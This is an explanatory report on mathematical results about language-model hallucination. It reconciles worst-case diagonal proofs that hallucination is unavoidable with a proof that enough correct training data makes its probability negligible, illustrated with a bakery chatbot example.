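# Unavoidable hallucinations and how often they occur: worst-case proofs and error probabilities for language models

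## Two different claims: some input fails, and inputs fail often

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes a piece of text and returns another. Sometimes the returned text is fluent but false, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote. Researchers call this hallucination. Most research on it is empirical, measuring how often it happens and testing possible ways to reduce it. A smaller group of researchers studies what can be proved about it mathematically, and two of their results seem, on first reading, to contradict each other.

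In January 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published *Hallucination is Inevitable*, which proves that hallucination cannot be eliminated from large language models. Suzuki, He and colleagues replied in February 2025 with *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, revised that May. They accept that every model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, but prove that enough correct training data pushes the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level. Readers took the two results to conflict because an error that nobody can eliminate sounds frequent, while an error of negligible probability sounds as if it has been eliminated. Neither proof makes assumptions about grammar or meaning, which also makes the results seem incompatible.

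The claim that hallucinations are inevitable reached the press first. Suzuki, in slides also titled *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, lists Nature's *AI hallucinations can't be stopped* (2025) and a Wikipedia article as discussions that presume it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that experts at the National University of Singapore believe hallucinations will never completely disappear. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* also gives a rate of around 3 to 5 percent, the lowest at the time among the models that the AI company Vectara tracks on a leaderboard. Amr Awadallah, who runs Vectara, explains the rate in the article by saying that a model can hold only so much information and fills in the blanks where it cannot recall its training data exactly. The 2024 proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli gives no rate. They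 concede that their set-up gives little insight from a probabilistic perspective, and they list measuring hallucination risk among their open problems.

### The definitions, with a bakery

Suppose a bakery sells loaves at £3 each and puts a chatbot on its website to quote prices.

The alphabet Σ consists of letters, digits, punctuation marks and the space. A string is a finite sequence of these symbols, and Σ* is the set of all strings. Both "How much are 4 loaves?" and "xq7??" are in Σ*. The set is infinite because a string can have any finite length. Deployed models do limit length, but the theorems ignore this limit. Although the set is infinite, we can write all its strings in a single list, shortest first, which matters for the probabilities below.

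Both papers define a language model as a computable function h from Σ* to Σ*, meaning a program that stops after finitely many steps on every string and returns one string. The definition doesn't restrict network architecture or size, which is why the results apply so widely. Such a model always gives the same answer to the same question. Real chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, but Suzuki considers only deterministic models, for simplicity and to match the 2024 paper.

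The papers differ in how they define the ground truth, which fixes the correct answers. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli use a computable function f that assigns each input exactly one correct output. If f("How much are 4 loaves?") is "£12", then a chatbot that replies "Twelve pounds" is wrong. Suzuki and colleagues assign each input s a set F₀(s) of acceptable outputs, which may hold "£12", "Twelve pounds" and "That comes to £12". The set must never be empty, so even "xq7??" has some acceptable reply, perhaps "Sorry, I can only quote prices". They don't require F₀ to be computable. Apart from the computability requirement, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's definition is the special case in which every set has one member.

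A model hallucinates on an input s when h(s) is not in F₀(s). Under this definition, the wrong answers "£13" and "£1,000,000" count the same, and "I don't know" is a hallucination unless the ground truth lists it as acceptable. It also makes no difference whether the error came from bad training data, an arithmetic slip or invention. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also apply the word to a whole model. For them, a model is free of hallucination only if, after some finite amount of training, it agrees with the ground truth on every string in Σ*. A wrong answer on a single string disqualifies the model at that stage of training, even if no customer will ever type that string.

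Nothing so far depends on how often people ask each question. The query distribution, written μ, gives each string the probability that the next customer types it. Suppose half of the bakery's customers ask about one loaf, a quarter about two, an eighth about three, and so on, always in the same wording. Every other string has probability zero.

The hallucination probability of a model h is then

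HP(h) = Pr( h(S) ∉ F₀(S) ),

where S is a random question with distribution μ. Learning theory knows this quantity as the 0-1 risk, because each question costs 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and HP is the average cost. A chatbot that misquotes only the price of two loaves has HP = 1/4. One that errs only on strings like "xq7??" has HP = 0, although by the 2024 standard it is not free of hallucination.

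### An infinite set of failures with a tiny probability

Now suppose the chatbot is right for orders of up to m loaves and wrong for every larger order. It fails on infinitely many inputs, but how often does a customer get a wrong answer?

Let i be the number of loaves beyond the first, so that i = 0, 1, 2, … has probability (1/2)^(i+1). These probabilities add up to 1, as they should. The chatbot fails exactly when i is at least m, and the total probability of that is

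(1/2)^(m+1) + (1/2)^(m+2) + (1/2)^(m+3) + … = (1/2)^m.

With m = 10, the chatbot misleads about one customer in a thousand. With m = 20, it misleads fewer than one in a million, although the set of failing inputs is still infinite. Suzuki and colleagues use the same integers to reconcile the two theorems, but their text mistakenly gives the integer i the probability (1/2)^i, which makes the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. The exponent i+1 comes from Suzuki's slides and makes the tail probability exactly (1/2)^m.

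The halves are only for convenience, and the argument works for any query distribution over Σ*. If we add up the probabilities of the strings one by one, the total approaches 1, so it passes any chosen level below 100 percent, such as 99.9999 percent, after finitely many strings. The infinitely many remaining strings share what is left. Every query distribution over Σ* therefore has infinite sets of inputs that almost nobody asks about.

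An infinite set of failures can be harmful. As four versions of the bakery's chatbot show, a model can fail on many inputs that together are improbable, or on a few that together are probable.

| The chatbot misquotes | Failing inputs | Hallucination probability |
|---|---|---|
| only the price of 21 loaves | 1 | about 1 in 2 million |
| only the price of 1 loaf | 1 | 1/2 |
| every order above 20 loaves | infinitely many | about 1 in a million |
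| every even number of loaves | infinitely many | 1/3 |

Of the four chatbots, the one that fails only on the most common question is the worst for customers. A chatbot that fails on at least one input, or even on infinitely many, can have any hallucination probability from 0 to 1.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make a similar point about a different kind of model. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over strings, so its output is random. If such a model gives every string some positive probability, as many do, it will sometimes produce false ones. They regard this as obvious. The size of the probability matters more, because hallucinations are rare if it is small. They prove a lower bound on the hallucination rate under certain conditions, but warn against reading their result as a proof that hallucination is inevitable.

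The 2024 and 2025 results fit together just as in the example of the chatbot that is right up to m loaves. The worst-case theorem comes from a diagonal argument, which builds a ground truth that differs from every model in a list. The argument does not depend on how often each input occurs, so the theorem still holds in the setting where Suzuki and colleagues prove their positive result, and they prove a version of it themselves. Their positive result uses a learner that only stores its training pairs, and each addition to the training data yields a new model. Under the worst-case ground truth, each of these models fails on infinitely many inputs, but the total probability of those inputs shrinks from one model to the next as the data grows. If μ gives every string a positive probability, every model's hallucination probability stays above zero under that ground truth, and the 2025 result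 is only that it can be made as close to zero as one likes.

### What "worst case" can range over

In a theorem about hallucination, at least four things can be as unfavourable as possible: the input, the ground truth, the query distribution and the training sample. Suzuki and colleagues read the 2024 theorem as a worst-case claim about the ground truth, and they say their own result holds even when the ground truth and the query distribution are both as unfavourable as possible.

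The simplest difference between the two claims is how they treat inputs. A worst-case guarantee requires a correct answer to every string, so a single counterexample refutes it. A low hallucination probability is a weaker requirement because it averages over inputs, and a very bad input hardly changes the average if it is very unlikely to occur.

It matters more whether the ground truth or the model is chosen first. The bakery's ground truth is fixed as "multiply by three". A few lines of code compute it correctly for any number of loaves, and no theorem rules out a chatbot that never misquotes the bakery's prices. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli prove that for any given model there is some computable ground truth, such as a contrived price list, that the model keeps getting wrong however many of the prices it has seen in training. That price list may depend on the model, but in a stronger version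 of the theorem, every model in a given list fails on the same ground truth. In both versions the ground truth is constructed to make the models fail, and neither version establishes whether the questions people actually ask have a ground truth like that.

The query distribution can be adversarial too, and again the order of choices matters. Suppose the bakery decides to collect 1,000 past questions with correct answers, and an adversary who knows that number then chooses the distribution that both past and future questions come from. The adversary can spread the questions evenly over a million different order sizes. A chatbot that only repeats stored answers has then seen at most 0.1 percent of them, and it fails on nearly everything else. The adversary loses this advantage if the distribution is chosen first and the bakery may collect as many questions as that distribution requires. Suzuki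 and colleagues prove their most general result in this second order. It covers every query distribution, but the amount of data may depend on the distribution.

The remaining factor is the training sample, which is random and may be unrepresentative. With the bakery's original customers, ten training questions will all concern a single loaf about once in a thousand times, and a chatbot trained on such a sample learns nothing about two loaves. No useful guarantee can hold for every possible sample, because the worst one repeats the same question forever. Suzuki and colleagues therefore use two tolerances. The first is the highest acceptable probability of hallucination. The second is the highest acceptable probability that a poor training sample produces a model that exceeds the first. They call hallucinations statistically negligible when enough correct data meets both tolerances, however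 small they are.

The negative claim, in its 2025 version, is that there is a ground truth for which every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. The positive claim is that there is a training procedure such that, for every query distribution and every pair of tolerances, some amount of correct data is enough to meet those tolerances for every ground truth.

Refuting the negative claim would require showing that every ground truth has a model that fails on at most finitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues neither prove this nor try to. Refuting the positive claim would require showing that, for every training procedure, there is a query distribution and a pair of tolerances that no amount of correct data can meet for every ground truth. An infinite set of failing inputs isn't enough to show this, because the diagonal argument doesn't establish the set's total probability.

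## What the proofs of unavoidable failure establish

Georg Cantor introduced the diagonal argument in the nineteenth century to prove that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The usual version starts with any list of real numbers and builds a new number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, the second entry in its second digit, and so on. The new number therefore cannot be in the list. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) replaces the numbers with language models and the digits with the models' answers.

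### Models against inputs

Take four chatbots and four questions to the bakery, s₀ to s₃, which ask for the price of one, two, three and four loaves.

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **£3** | £6 | £9 | £12 |
| Model 1 | £3 | **£5** | £9 | £11 |
| Model 2 | £4 | £6 | **£8** | £12 |
| Model 3 | £3 | £6 | £9 | **£11** |
| Ground truth for Theorem 1 | £4 | £6 | £9 | £12 |
| Ground truth for Theorem 2 | £4 | £7 | £10 | £13 |

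For Theorem 1, the correct answer to sᵢ is model i's own answer (in bold) plus a pound, so every model in the list is wrong at least once. Theorem 1 guarantees only that, and models 0 and 2 are right on the other three questions. For answers that aren't prices, the correct answer to sᵢ can be the string that comes right after model i's answer in the list of all strings.

In the actual proof, each row is a model at one stage of its training. The order is model 0 untrained, model 1 untrained, model 0 after one sample, model 2 untrained, model 1 after one sample, model 0 after two, and so on, so that every stage of every model has a row. More training doesn't help, because the better-trained version has its own row. The training samples are correct prices, which the proof defines row by row. This isn't circular, because a model with j training samples never comes before row j, and its samples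 concern only s₀ to sⱼ₋₁, whose prices are settled by then.

Xu and colleagues use Theorem 2 to answer the objection that hallucination could be negligible if each model need only fail once. The correct answer to sᵢ must now differ from the answers of models 0 through i. In the table, it is £1 more than the highest of those answers. Model k therefore fails on sₖ and every later input. The four prices in the bottom row happen to fit a sensible rule, £3 a loaf plus £1 for a bag. If a chatbot in row 57 quotes prices by that rule, the ground truth differs from the rule's price on s₅₇ and every later input.

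The objection was about how much the failures matter, and Theorem 2 only establishes how many there are. Its proof uses a list of models, a list of strings and a way of picking a string that differs from the models' answers, but no probabilities. Suppose the inputs are only the bakery's questions, asked by the customers in the earlier example. Model k is guaranteed to fail on the questions from sₖ onward, which have a total probability of (1/2)^k. This is 1 for model 0 and about one in a million for model 20. Row numbers are also arbitrary. If models 0 and 20 swap rows, the construction yields another ground truth and their guaranteed failure rates swap too, so the guaranteed rate isn't a property of the model.

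Theorems 1 and 2 apply to any computably enumerable set of models, meaning any set that a program can list. The ground truth is then computable too, because a program can find the correct answer to sᵢ by running the first i + 1 models on it and choosing an answer that none of them gave. Xu and colleagues point out that one such set contains all current language models, because these models run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length.

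No program can list *all* computable models, though. If one could, Theorem 1 would turn its list into a computable ground truth. That ground truth would be a program that answers every string, so it would itself be a model in the list, say in row n. But it differs from row n on sₙ, which is a contradiction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) wrongly concludes that a computable enumeration of the computable models exists because they are countable.

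Theorem 3 covers all computable models by taking them one at a time. A program can list all the training stages of a single model, so for every model there is a computable ground truth on which it fails infinitely often at every stage. However, the ground truth may now differ from model to model, as Xu and colleagues note in a footnote.

It follows that no model can eliminate hallucination by checking its own work. A group of models voting on the answer can't either, because the group is also a computable function. Neither result limits how far self-checking or voting can reduce hallucination.

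### If the model comes first

A proof against a single model h, whose training is over, needs no table. Let the correct answer f(s) be the string that comes after h(s) in the list of all strings. The model is then wrong on every input, so its hallucination probability is 1 on every query distribution. This result is useless as a forecast because f is defined from the model's own answers, and it has no bearing on a ground truth that nobody chose against the model. Even for f, a second model that runs h and returns the next string is never wrong.

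The trick works against any finite number of models at once, because there is always some string that none of them returned. It can fail against an infinite list of models, because their answers to a single question may include every string. Theorem 2 therefore allows model k to be right on the inputs before sₖ. Training a single model also produces an infinite list, with one model per stage. If the model stores its samples and repeats them, it is right at each stage about everything stored so far. The positive theorem of Suzuki and colleagues starts from this fact.

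A theorem about rankings shows how much it can matter whether the correct answer is fixed before or after the model replies. Xu and colleagues consider an unknown ranking, of films for instance. The model is given every comparison among the first 2n films and must then answer whether one new film ranks below another new film. Either order is consistent with the earlier comparisons, so the construction can always pick the one that makes the model's answer wrong. If a coin toss settled the order before the model replied, the model's chance of being wrong would drop from 1 to 1/2, even though it would have no more information about the films.

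*Hallucination is Inevitable* includes a positive theorem in an appendix for cases like the bakery's, where the real prices are fixed before anyone builds the chatbot. For any set of computable ground truths that a program can list, there is a single learner that will be free of hallucination on each of them after seeing a suitable finite set of samples. The learner can go down the list and use the first rule that fits all the samples so far. Suppose the list contains every rule of the form "a pounds a loaf plus b pounds for a bag", in whole pounds. The correct prices of two orders of different sizes determine a and b, and the chatbot is then right about every order size.

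Whether hallucination is inevitable in practice therefore depends on which function is the ground truth in the real world. Xu and colleagues argue that the impossibility carries over because their formal world is part of the real one. In an e-mail to Scientific American, they wrote that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". Theorem 3 proves that there is a function the model cannot learn, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will ever want that function's values. Their claim that models will hallucinate "when used as general problem solvers" is better supported, provided that "general" means able to learn every computable function from samples.

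### One ground truth for every model

In their Theorem 8, Suzuki and colleagues strengthen the negative result by giving a single ground truth on which every computable model hallucinates infinitely often. The proof is the same as for Theorem 2, except that the list contains all computable models. The correct answer to the i-th string is the first string, in the list of all strings, that none of the first i models returns. No program can produce this list of models, but the list exists because there are only countably many programs. Its existence is enough, because the proof doesn't require the ground truth to be computable.

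Theorem 8 is technically stronger than the 2024 theorems in that its ground truth does not depend on the model. But the ground truth can no longer be computable, because a program that computed it would be a language model that never hallucinates.

| Theorem | Models covered | Ground truth | Each model fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Xu and colleagues | any list a program can produce | one for the list, computable | at least one input |
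| 2, Xu and colleagues | any list a program can produce | one for the list, computable | infinitely many inputs |
| 3, Xu and colleagues | any single computable model | depends on the model, computable | infinitely many inputs |
| 8, Suzuki and colleagues | all computable models | one for all, not computable | infinitely many inputs |

A familiar problem can have a ground truth like the one in Theorem 8. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. If a computable model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of the right answers for those programs would produce an algorithm that solves the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists, so every computable model is wrong about infinitely many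 programs.

This is the most convincing example here of unavoidable failure, because nobody chose the ground truth to suit the proof. But the proof does not give a failure rate, and it does not show whether the programs people ask about are among the infinitely many hard ones.

Shi and colleagues also extend the diagonal argument to models that choose their answers at random, as most chatbots do. They choose a ground truth that makes each model's most probable answer to one particular question wrong. If there are N possible answers, the most probable one has a probability of at least 1/N, so the model errs on that question with at least that probability. This bound is weak. With a million possible answers, it guarantees only that the probability of an error on that question is at least one in a million, and it doesn't take into account how often people ask the question.

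### Arguments from the halting problem

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, apply the halting problem to the model itself. They argue that hallucination has a non-zero probability at every stage of producing an answer. The stages are the training data, retrieving a fact, reading the user's intent, generating text and checking the result. They don't estimate any of these probabilities, so each could be one in two or one in a trillion. They accept that more capable models may hallucinate less often.

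Transformers, the architecture of most current models, can in theory simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide for every model and prompt whether the output will ever end. In the central step of their argument, Banerjee and colleagues infer from this that a model cannot determine in advance what it will generate, and that it can therefore generate anything, including falsehoods.

The premise fails for models in use, because developers usually cap the length of the output, and a capped model always stops. The inference is also doubtful. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes the argument as saying that models must hallucinate because they cannot detect and eliminate their own hallucinations. But a pocket calculator adds correctly without being able to check its sums.

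The proof about retrieving facts contains a mistake. It assumes a procedure that decides whether a machine accepts (answers yes to) *only* the string x, and uses this to decide whether the machine accepts x at all. If the machine accepts both x and y, the procedure returns no, even though the machine accepts x. The proof can be repaired by building a second machine that rejects everything except x and treats x as the original does, a construction that Banerjee and colleagues use later in the paper. Even the repaired proof shows only that no single procedure settles every case, not that a model will fail to retrieve any particular fact.

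They illustrate their claims with one prompt, which they gave to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It asks for a five-word sentence, with a phrase before it that counts the words still to come, another such phrase before that, and so on for as long as possible. The correct text would have no beginning, and all the chatbots got it wrong. But if no finite string counts as correct, the set of acceptable outputs is empty, and every output fails trivially. Suzuki and colleagues exclude empty sets for this reason. If the ground truth includes "These instructions never end" as an acceptable reply, a chatbot can answer the prompt correctly.

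### The test with strings of letters

Xu and colleagues also tested their claims on actual models, between December 2023 and May 2024. The main task was to list every string of length m over the letters a and b, with m up to 7, or over a, b and c, with m up to 5. For m = 2 and two letters, the answer is aa, ab, ba, bb. Each model had three runs per task and passed if at least one run contained all the right strings and no others, ignoring repeats. The researchers instructed the models to answer directly and not to reply with a script.

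| Model | Longest strings listed, two letters | Longest strings listed, three letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 (70B, compressed) | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 5, but not with x, y and z |

All five models failed at m = 7 with two letters, where the answer has 128 strings and 896 characters. The scores are out of date, since the models are from 2024 or earlier, but the question here is whether the theory predicted them.

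Xu and colleagues present the failures as consistent with a theoretical claim. There are 2^m strings of length m over two letters, so writing them all takes at least 2^m steps, and 2^m eventually exceeds any polynomial in m. A polynomial-time model must therefore fail once m is large enough. How large depends on the polynomial, and the argument doesn't specify one. If a model can write up to 1,000 × m² characters, for example, it can write 49,000 at m = 7, more than fifty times what the list needs. The list exceeds the limit only at m = 14, or later with a larger constant. The lower bound on running time is asymptotic, meaning it applies only to sufficiently large m, so it cannot be used to predict a failure at m = 7.

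The scores are also evidence against running time as the cause. GPT-4 Turbo listed all 243 strings of length 5 over a, b and c, which is 1,215 characters, but failed on the shorter list of 128 strings. It also failed to list the 243 strings when x, y and z replaced a, b and c, which changes neither the number of strings nor their length.

In another test, the models saw examples of an ordering and had to judge new comparisons. The ordering was the usual one for binary numbers, disguised by writing b for 0, a for 1 and a dollar sign for "less than". All five models failed. Again, the theorem about rankings doesn't explain the failure, because it requires an order constructed to make the model fail, and a very short program can compare binary numbers.

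The impossibility theorem doesn't explain the models' failures on an easier task, which was to return the first, second or fifth character of a string after seeing five examples. Xu and colleagues give this as a problem that some language models can learn without hallucinating. Yet every model tested failed to return the fifth character once the strings had 256 characters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 failed even with 16. The researchers suggest that the training data held too few examples of counting and indexing, or that the models fell short of what they could do in theory. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a similar criticism in Scientific American. He thought the proof seemed accurate but was too broad to explain particular errors, and noted that models hallucinate on simple requests too.

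### Refusals and outside knowledge

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory gives no probabilities and doesn't account for hallucinations on problems that models are able to solve, such as the character task. They also remark that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but this is true only if the ground truth accepts refusals.

A more important limit concerns models with outside help, such as a database, a search engine or rules that people have programmed in. Xu and colleagues think Theorem 3 doesn't apply to these models, because the help carries information about the ground truth that didn't come from training samples. Some kinds of help, such as a calculator, carry no such information. A chatbot with a calculator is still one computable function, so someone who picks the ground truth after seeing the pair can still make the chatbot fail, even with the calculator. Somebody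 wrote the bakery's price list after the bakery had set its prices, so a chatbot that looks up each price and copies it correctly is right about every order on the list.

Shi and colleagues model retrieval as an oracle, a source that returns the correct answer to every question, and prove that a model that copies the oracle never hallucinates. They call this an "absolute escape", but the result depends entirely on the assumption about the oracle. A real database is finite and may contain errors. If a customer asks whether the rye contains nuts, the bakery's price list doesn't have the answer, and the chatbot can rely only on its training.

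## How the probability of hallucination can be driven towards zero

The bakery could fill such gaps by recording every question customers ask and a correct staff reply to each. Its chatbot would look up each new question and repeat the stored reply, or return the empty string (a reply with no symbols) if the question isn't in the record. Suzuki and colleagues call this training procedure a rote memorizer, and it is sufficient for their positive theorem.

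The memorizer takes m training pairs (s₁, y₁), …, (sₘ, yₘ), each a question with a reply, and turns them into a model:

1. Start with an empty dictionary d.
2. For each pair in turn, set d[sᵢ] = yᵢ. If the same question comes up again, the later reply replaces the earlier one.
3. Return the model that answers a string s with d[s] if the dictionary has an entry for s, and with the empty string otherwise.

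The result is a finite table with a default reply, so it is computable and counts as a language model under the definition in both papers. It contains no arithmetic or grammar. If the record holds "How much are 4 loaves?", the chatbot still returns nothing when a customer leaves out the question mark, because that is a different string. Suzuki and colleagues use the memorizer to make the proof possible and don't suggest using it in practice.

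### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

The positive result is Theorem 21 in the revised paper. It assumes that the training questions are drawn independently from μ, the distribution that later questions also come from. The assumption fails if customers start asking about cakes. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) acknowledges that hallucination can be largely mitigated when training and later use match, but argues that it is inevitable in an open world, where they may not match.

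The theorem also assumes that every reply in the training data is acceptable, which Suzuki and colleagues admit is a strong assumption in practice. They say, without giving details, that the argument essentially still works if the most frequent reply to each question is acceptable. The memorizer would then have to store the most frequent reply instead of the latest one. Suppose one record in ten is wrong, independently of the others, and the staff always word a correct price in the same way. If the chatbot compares three records of the same question, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. More repetitions lower this further but require more data. But if most of the records give last year's price, the chatbot will keep quoting it however many records the bakery collects.

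Finally, there has to be enough data, and the amount can be enormous.

The ground truth F₀ still need not be computable. For example, no algorithm solves the halting problem, but a finite table can hold the right answers for the thousand programs that people ask about most. The memorizer only repeats answers, so no algorithm for producing them needs to exist.

To state the guarantee in symbols, let M be the training procedure, T the random sequence of m training pairs and M(T) the resulting model. Write ε_H for the tolerated hallucination probability and ε_T for the tolerated probability of a poor training sample. The guarantee is that there is a number m̄ such that

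Pr( HP(M(T)) < ε_H ) ≥ 1 − ε_T

for every m ≥ m̄ and every ground truth F₀. The outer probability is over the random training sample. The definition follows a standard framework in learning theory called probably approximately correct learning, in which "approximately" corresponds to ε_H and "probably" to ε_T.

Theorem 21 establishes that a single training procedure M meets this guarantee in two versions:

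- In the uniform version, the developer knows a lower bound G(n) on the probability that a question has at most n symbols, and G(n) approaches 1 as n grows. For every pair of tolerances, one m̄ works for all query distributions that satisfy the bound.
- In the non-uniform version, the developer knows nothing about μ. For every pair of tolerances and every μ there is a sufficient m̄, but it may depend on μ.

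If the form on the bakery's website accepts at most 100 characters, then G(100) = 1, and the bakery can calculate a sufficient number of records before it opens. Without a length limit, it knows only that some number of records will be enough for its customers.

The same m̄ works for every ground truth because the set of stored questions doesn't depend on the replies. Suppose an adversary chooses all the correct replies after seeing the questions in the training sample. The staff still record the replies he chose, so the chatbot is right about every stored question. He can make it fail only on questions outside the record, and their total probability was fixed when the sample was drawn. The same limit applies to the diagonal argument when it is used against a memorizer.

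The May 2025 revision introduced the distinction between the two guarantees. In the first version, from that February, Suzuki and colleagues proved only the result with a known length bound, and remarked that no fixed training procedure could make hallucinations negligible on every query distribution. That remark was wrong under their own definition, which let the amount of data depend on the distribution, and the memorizer is a counterexample. They had shown that no single *amount* of data is enough for every distribution.

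The revision also changed the title, which originally called hallucinations "statistically negligible" and now says that they "can be made statistically negligible". The original wording sounds like a description of existing chatbots, but the theorem proves only what enough correct data could achieve, which is what the new wording describes.

### The proof

The proof divides all possible questions into long ones, rare short ones and the rest. It allows for hallucinations on the first two groups, and shows that the training sample probably contains every question in the third. Let A be the number of symbols in the alphabet, and let ε be the smaller of the two tolerances.

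Start by cutting off the long questions. Choose n so that G(n) ≥ 1 − ε/2. A question with more than n symbols then has a probability of at most ε/2, and the proof counts all such questions as errors. The number of strings that remain is

k = 1 + A + A² + … + Aⁿ,

which is less than A^(n+1).

Now set aside every short question with a probability below ε/(2k). There are at most k of these, so their total probability is less than ε/2. The proof counts them as errors as well. (Suzuki and colleagues rank the short strings by probability and discard them from the bottom, which leads to the same threshold.)

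Each remaining question has a probability of at least ε/(2k). One random training question differs from it with probability at most 1 − ε/(2k), so the chance that all m training questions differ from it is at most

(1 − ε/(2k))^m ≤ e^(−mε/(2k)).

That is the chance of missing one particular question. The chance of missing at least one of them is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, a fact known as the union bound. Since at most k questions remain,

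Pr(some remaining question is missing) ≤ k · e^(−mε/(2k)) ≤ A^(n+1) · e^(−mε/(2A^(n+1))).

The right-hand side is below ε as soon as

m > (2A^(n+1)/ε) · ln(A^(n+1)/ε).

With probability greater than 1 − ε, the sample contains every remaining question. In that case, the memorizer can err only on long or rare questions, so its hallucination probability is less than ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Since ε is no larger than either tolerance, the guarantee holds.

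The condition on m involves only A, ε and n, and n comes from the bound G. The same m therefore works for every distribution that satisfies the bound, which proves the uniform version. For the non-uniform version, every string has a finite length, so for any μ the probability of a question with at most n symbols approaches 1 as n grows. This means μ's own length distribution can replace G, but n and therefore m then depend on μ.

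The published proposition uses the size of Σ*, the set of all strings, where it should use the size of the alphabet Σ. Taken literally, it would require infinite data, but the proof in the appendix has the correct symbol in its final condition. The appendix also uses a memorizer that discards questions above a certain length, whereas the one in Suzuki's slides stores everything. The proof covers both, because every stored reply is acceptable and so storing the long questions can't introduce an error.

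The same reasoning applies to the bakery's original customers, half of whom ask about one loaf, a quarter about two, and so on. Orders above seven loaves, which have a total probability of 1/128, can be set aside. The rarest remaining question, about seven loaves, also has probability 1/128. The probability that it is missing from a record of 1,000 questions is (127/128)^1000, or about 0.04 percent, and including the six more common questions barely raises this. After 1,000 questions, the chance that the chatbot's hallucination probability exceeds 1/128 is therefore less than 1 in 2,500.

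### Both theorems true of the same model

The following example, derived for this report rather than taken from either paper, combines infinitely many errors with a vanishing error probability. The list s₀, s₁, s₂, … contains all strings, and the correct answer is always "yes". The memorizer is trained on the first k strings, s₀ to s_(k−1).

The resulting model is right on those k inputs. It returns the empty string on every other input, so it is wrong on infinitely many. Its hallucination probability is exactly the probability of the inputs it has not seen:

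HP = μ(s_k) + μ(s_(k+1)) + … = 1 − [μ(s₀) + … + μ(s_(k−1))].

The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so the sum in brackets approaches 1 as k grows, and HP approaches 0. This happens even though there are infinitely many wrong answers at every stage. If the training inputs are a random sample instead of the first k strings, HP is the total probability of the strings missing from the sample, which statisticians call the missing mass.

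How fast HP falls depends on μ. With the halving probabilities of the bakery's customers, 20 stored answers bring it below one in a million. If instead μ(sᵢ) = 1/((i+1)(i+2)), the first string has probability 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. These probabilities also add up to 1, but HP with k stored answers is 1/(k+1), so reaching one in a million takes about a million stored answers. A distribution with a heavier tail would need even more. This is why the amount of data in the non-uniform version has to depend on the distribution.

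The infinitely many failures in this example come from the memorizer's design, not from any impossibility theorem, since a program that always prints "yes" is never wrong. The impossibility applies if we replace "yes" with the ground truth from Theorem 8. In the list of all computable models used in that theorem, the model in row r is wrong on s_r and on every later input.

Suppose we train the memorizer again on the first k strings, this time with the correct answers under the new ground truth. The result is a computable model, so it appears in some row r of the list. It is right on s₀ to s_(k−1), but the model in row r is wrong on s_r, so r can't be less than k. The more answers the memorizer has stored, the further down the list it must be, and the later its guaranteed failures begin.

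Every stage of the memorizer is therefore wrong on infinitely many inputs, as Theorem 8 requires. It errs only on s_k and later inputs, so HP is at most μ(s_k) + μ(s_(k+1)) + …, which still approaches 0 as k grows.

### From a lookup table to a neural network

The memorizer is a very effective counterexample to the claim that, on a fixed query distribution, computability alone keeps every training procedure above some positive error rate. It is just a lookup table, and this simplicity makes the proof more convincing because there is no step where an unrealistic assumption about networks or language could enter.

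For the same reason, the proof provides little information about neural networks. Unlike the memorizer's table, which grows with every new question, a neural network has a fixed number of weights. Developers adjust these weights, usually to make the training text more probable, but the trained network may still fail to reproduce facts from that text. Most of the text also doesn't consist of questions with acceptable replies. Theorem 21 therefore doesn't establish that a network trained on the memorizer's data would have the memorizer's error rate, or even that its error rate would approach zero.

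Suzuki's slides mention proofs that transformers can approximate continuous functions, and explain that these proofs don't settle this dispute because the diagonal results concern strings, which are discrete, and a reply to them needs a discrete setting too. Even for continuous functions, approximation theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

On an unseen question, the memorizer returns an empty reply, which the formal definition counts as a hallucination unless the ground truth accepts it. In ordinary usage, a hallucination is a fluent but false statement. By that definition, a memorizer with correct training data never hallucinates, even if it has stored only one reply, because it either repeats something true or returns nothing. In ordinary language, then, Theorem 21 bounds how often the memorizer fails to answer.

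Networks seldom give an empty reply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as exams can. If they are right, a network that guesses could mislead people far more often than a memorizer that gives an empty reply, even if both lack the answers to the same questions. The 0-1 risk doesn't capture this difference when the ground truth counts an empty reply as wrong.

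However, the lookup table can help a network directly if the bakery puts it in front of the network, so that the network handles only questions that the table doesn't contain. The combined system is wrong only when the network gets a new question wrong. Its hallucination probability can't exceed the network's own, and it approaches zero as the table grows, by the same proof as before. If the network is wrong on 5 percent of questions, equally often on new and stored ones, and the table covers 60 percent of what customers ask, the combined rate is 2 percent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a table fills up with common questions first, and a network is likely to do better on those already.

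### Data, algorithms and diagonal arguments

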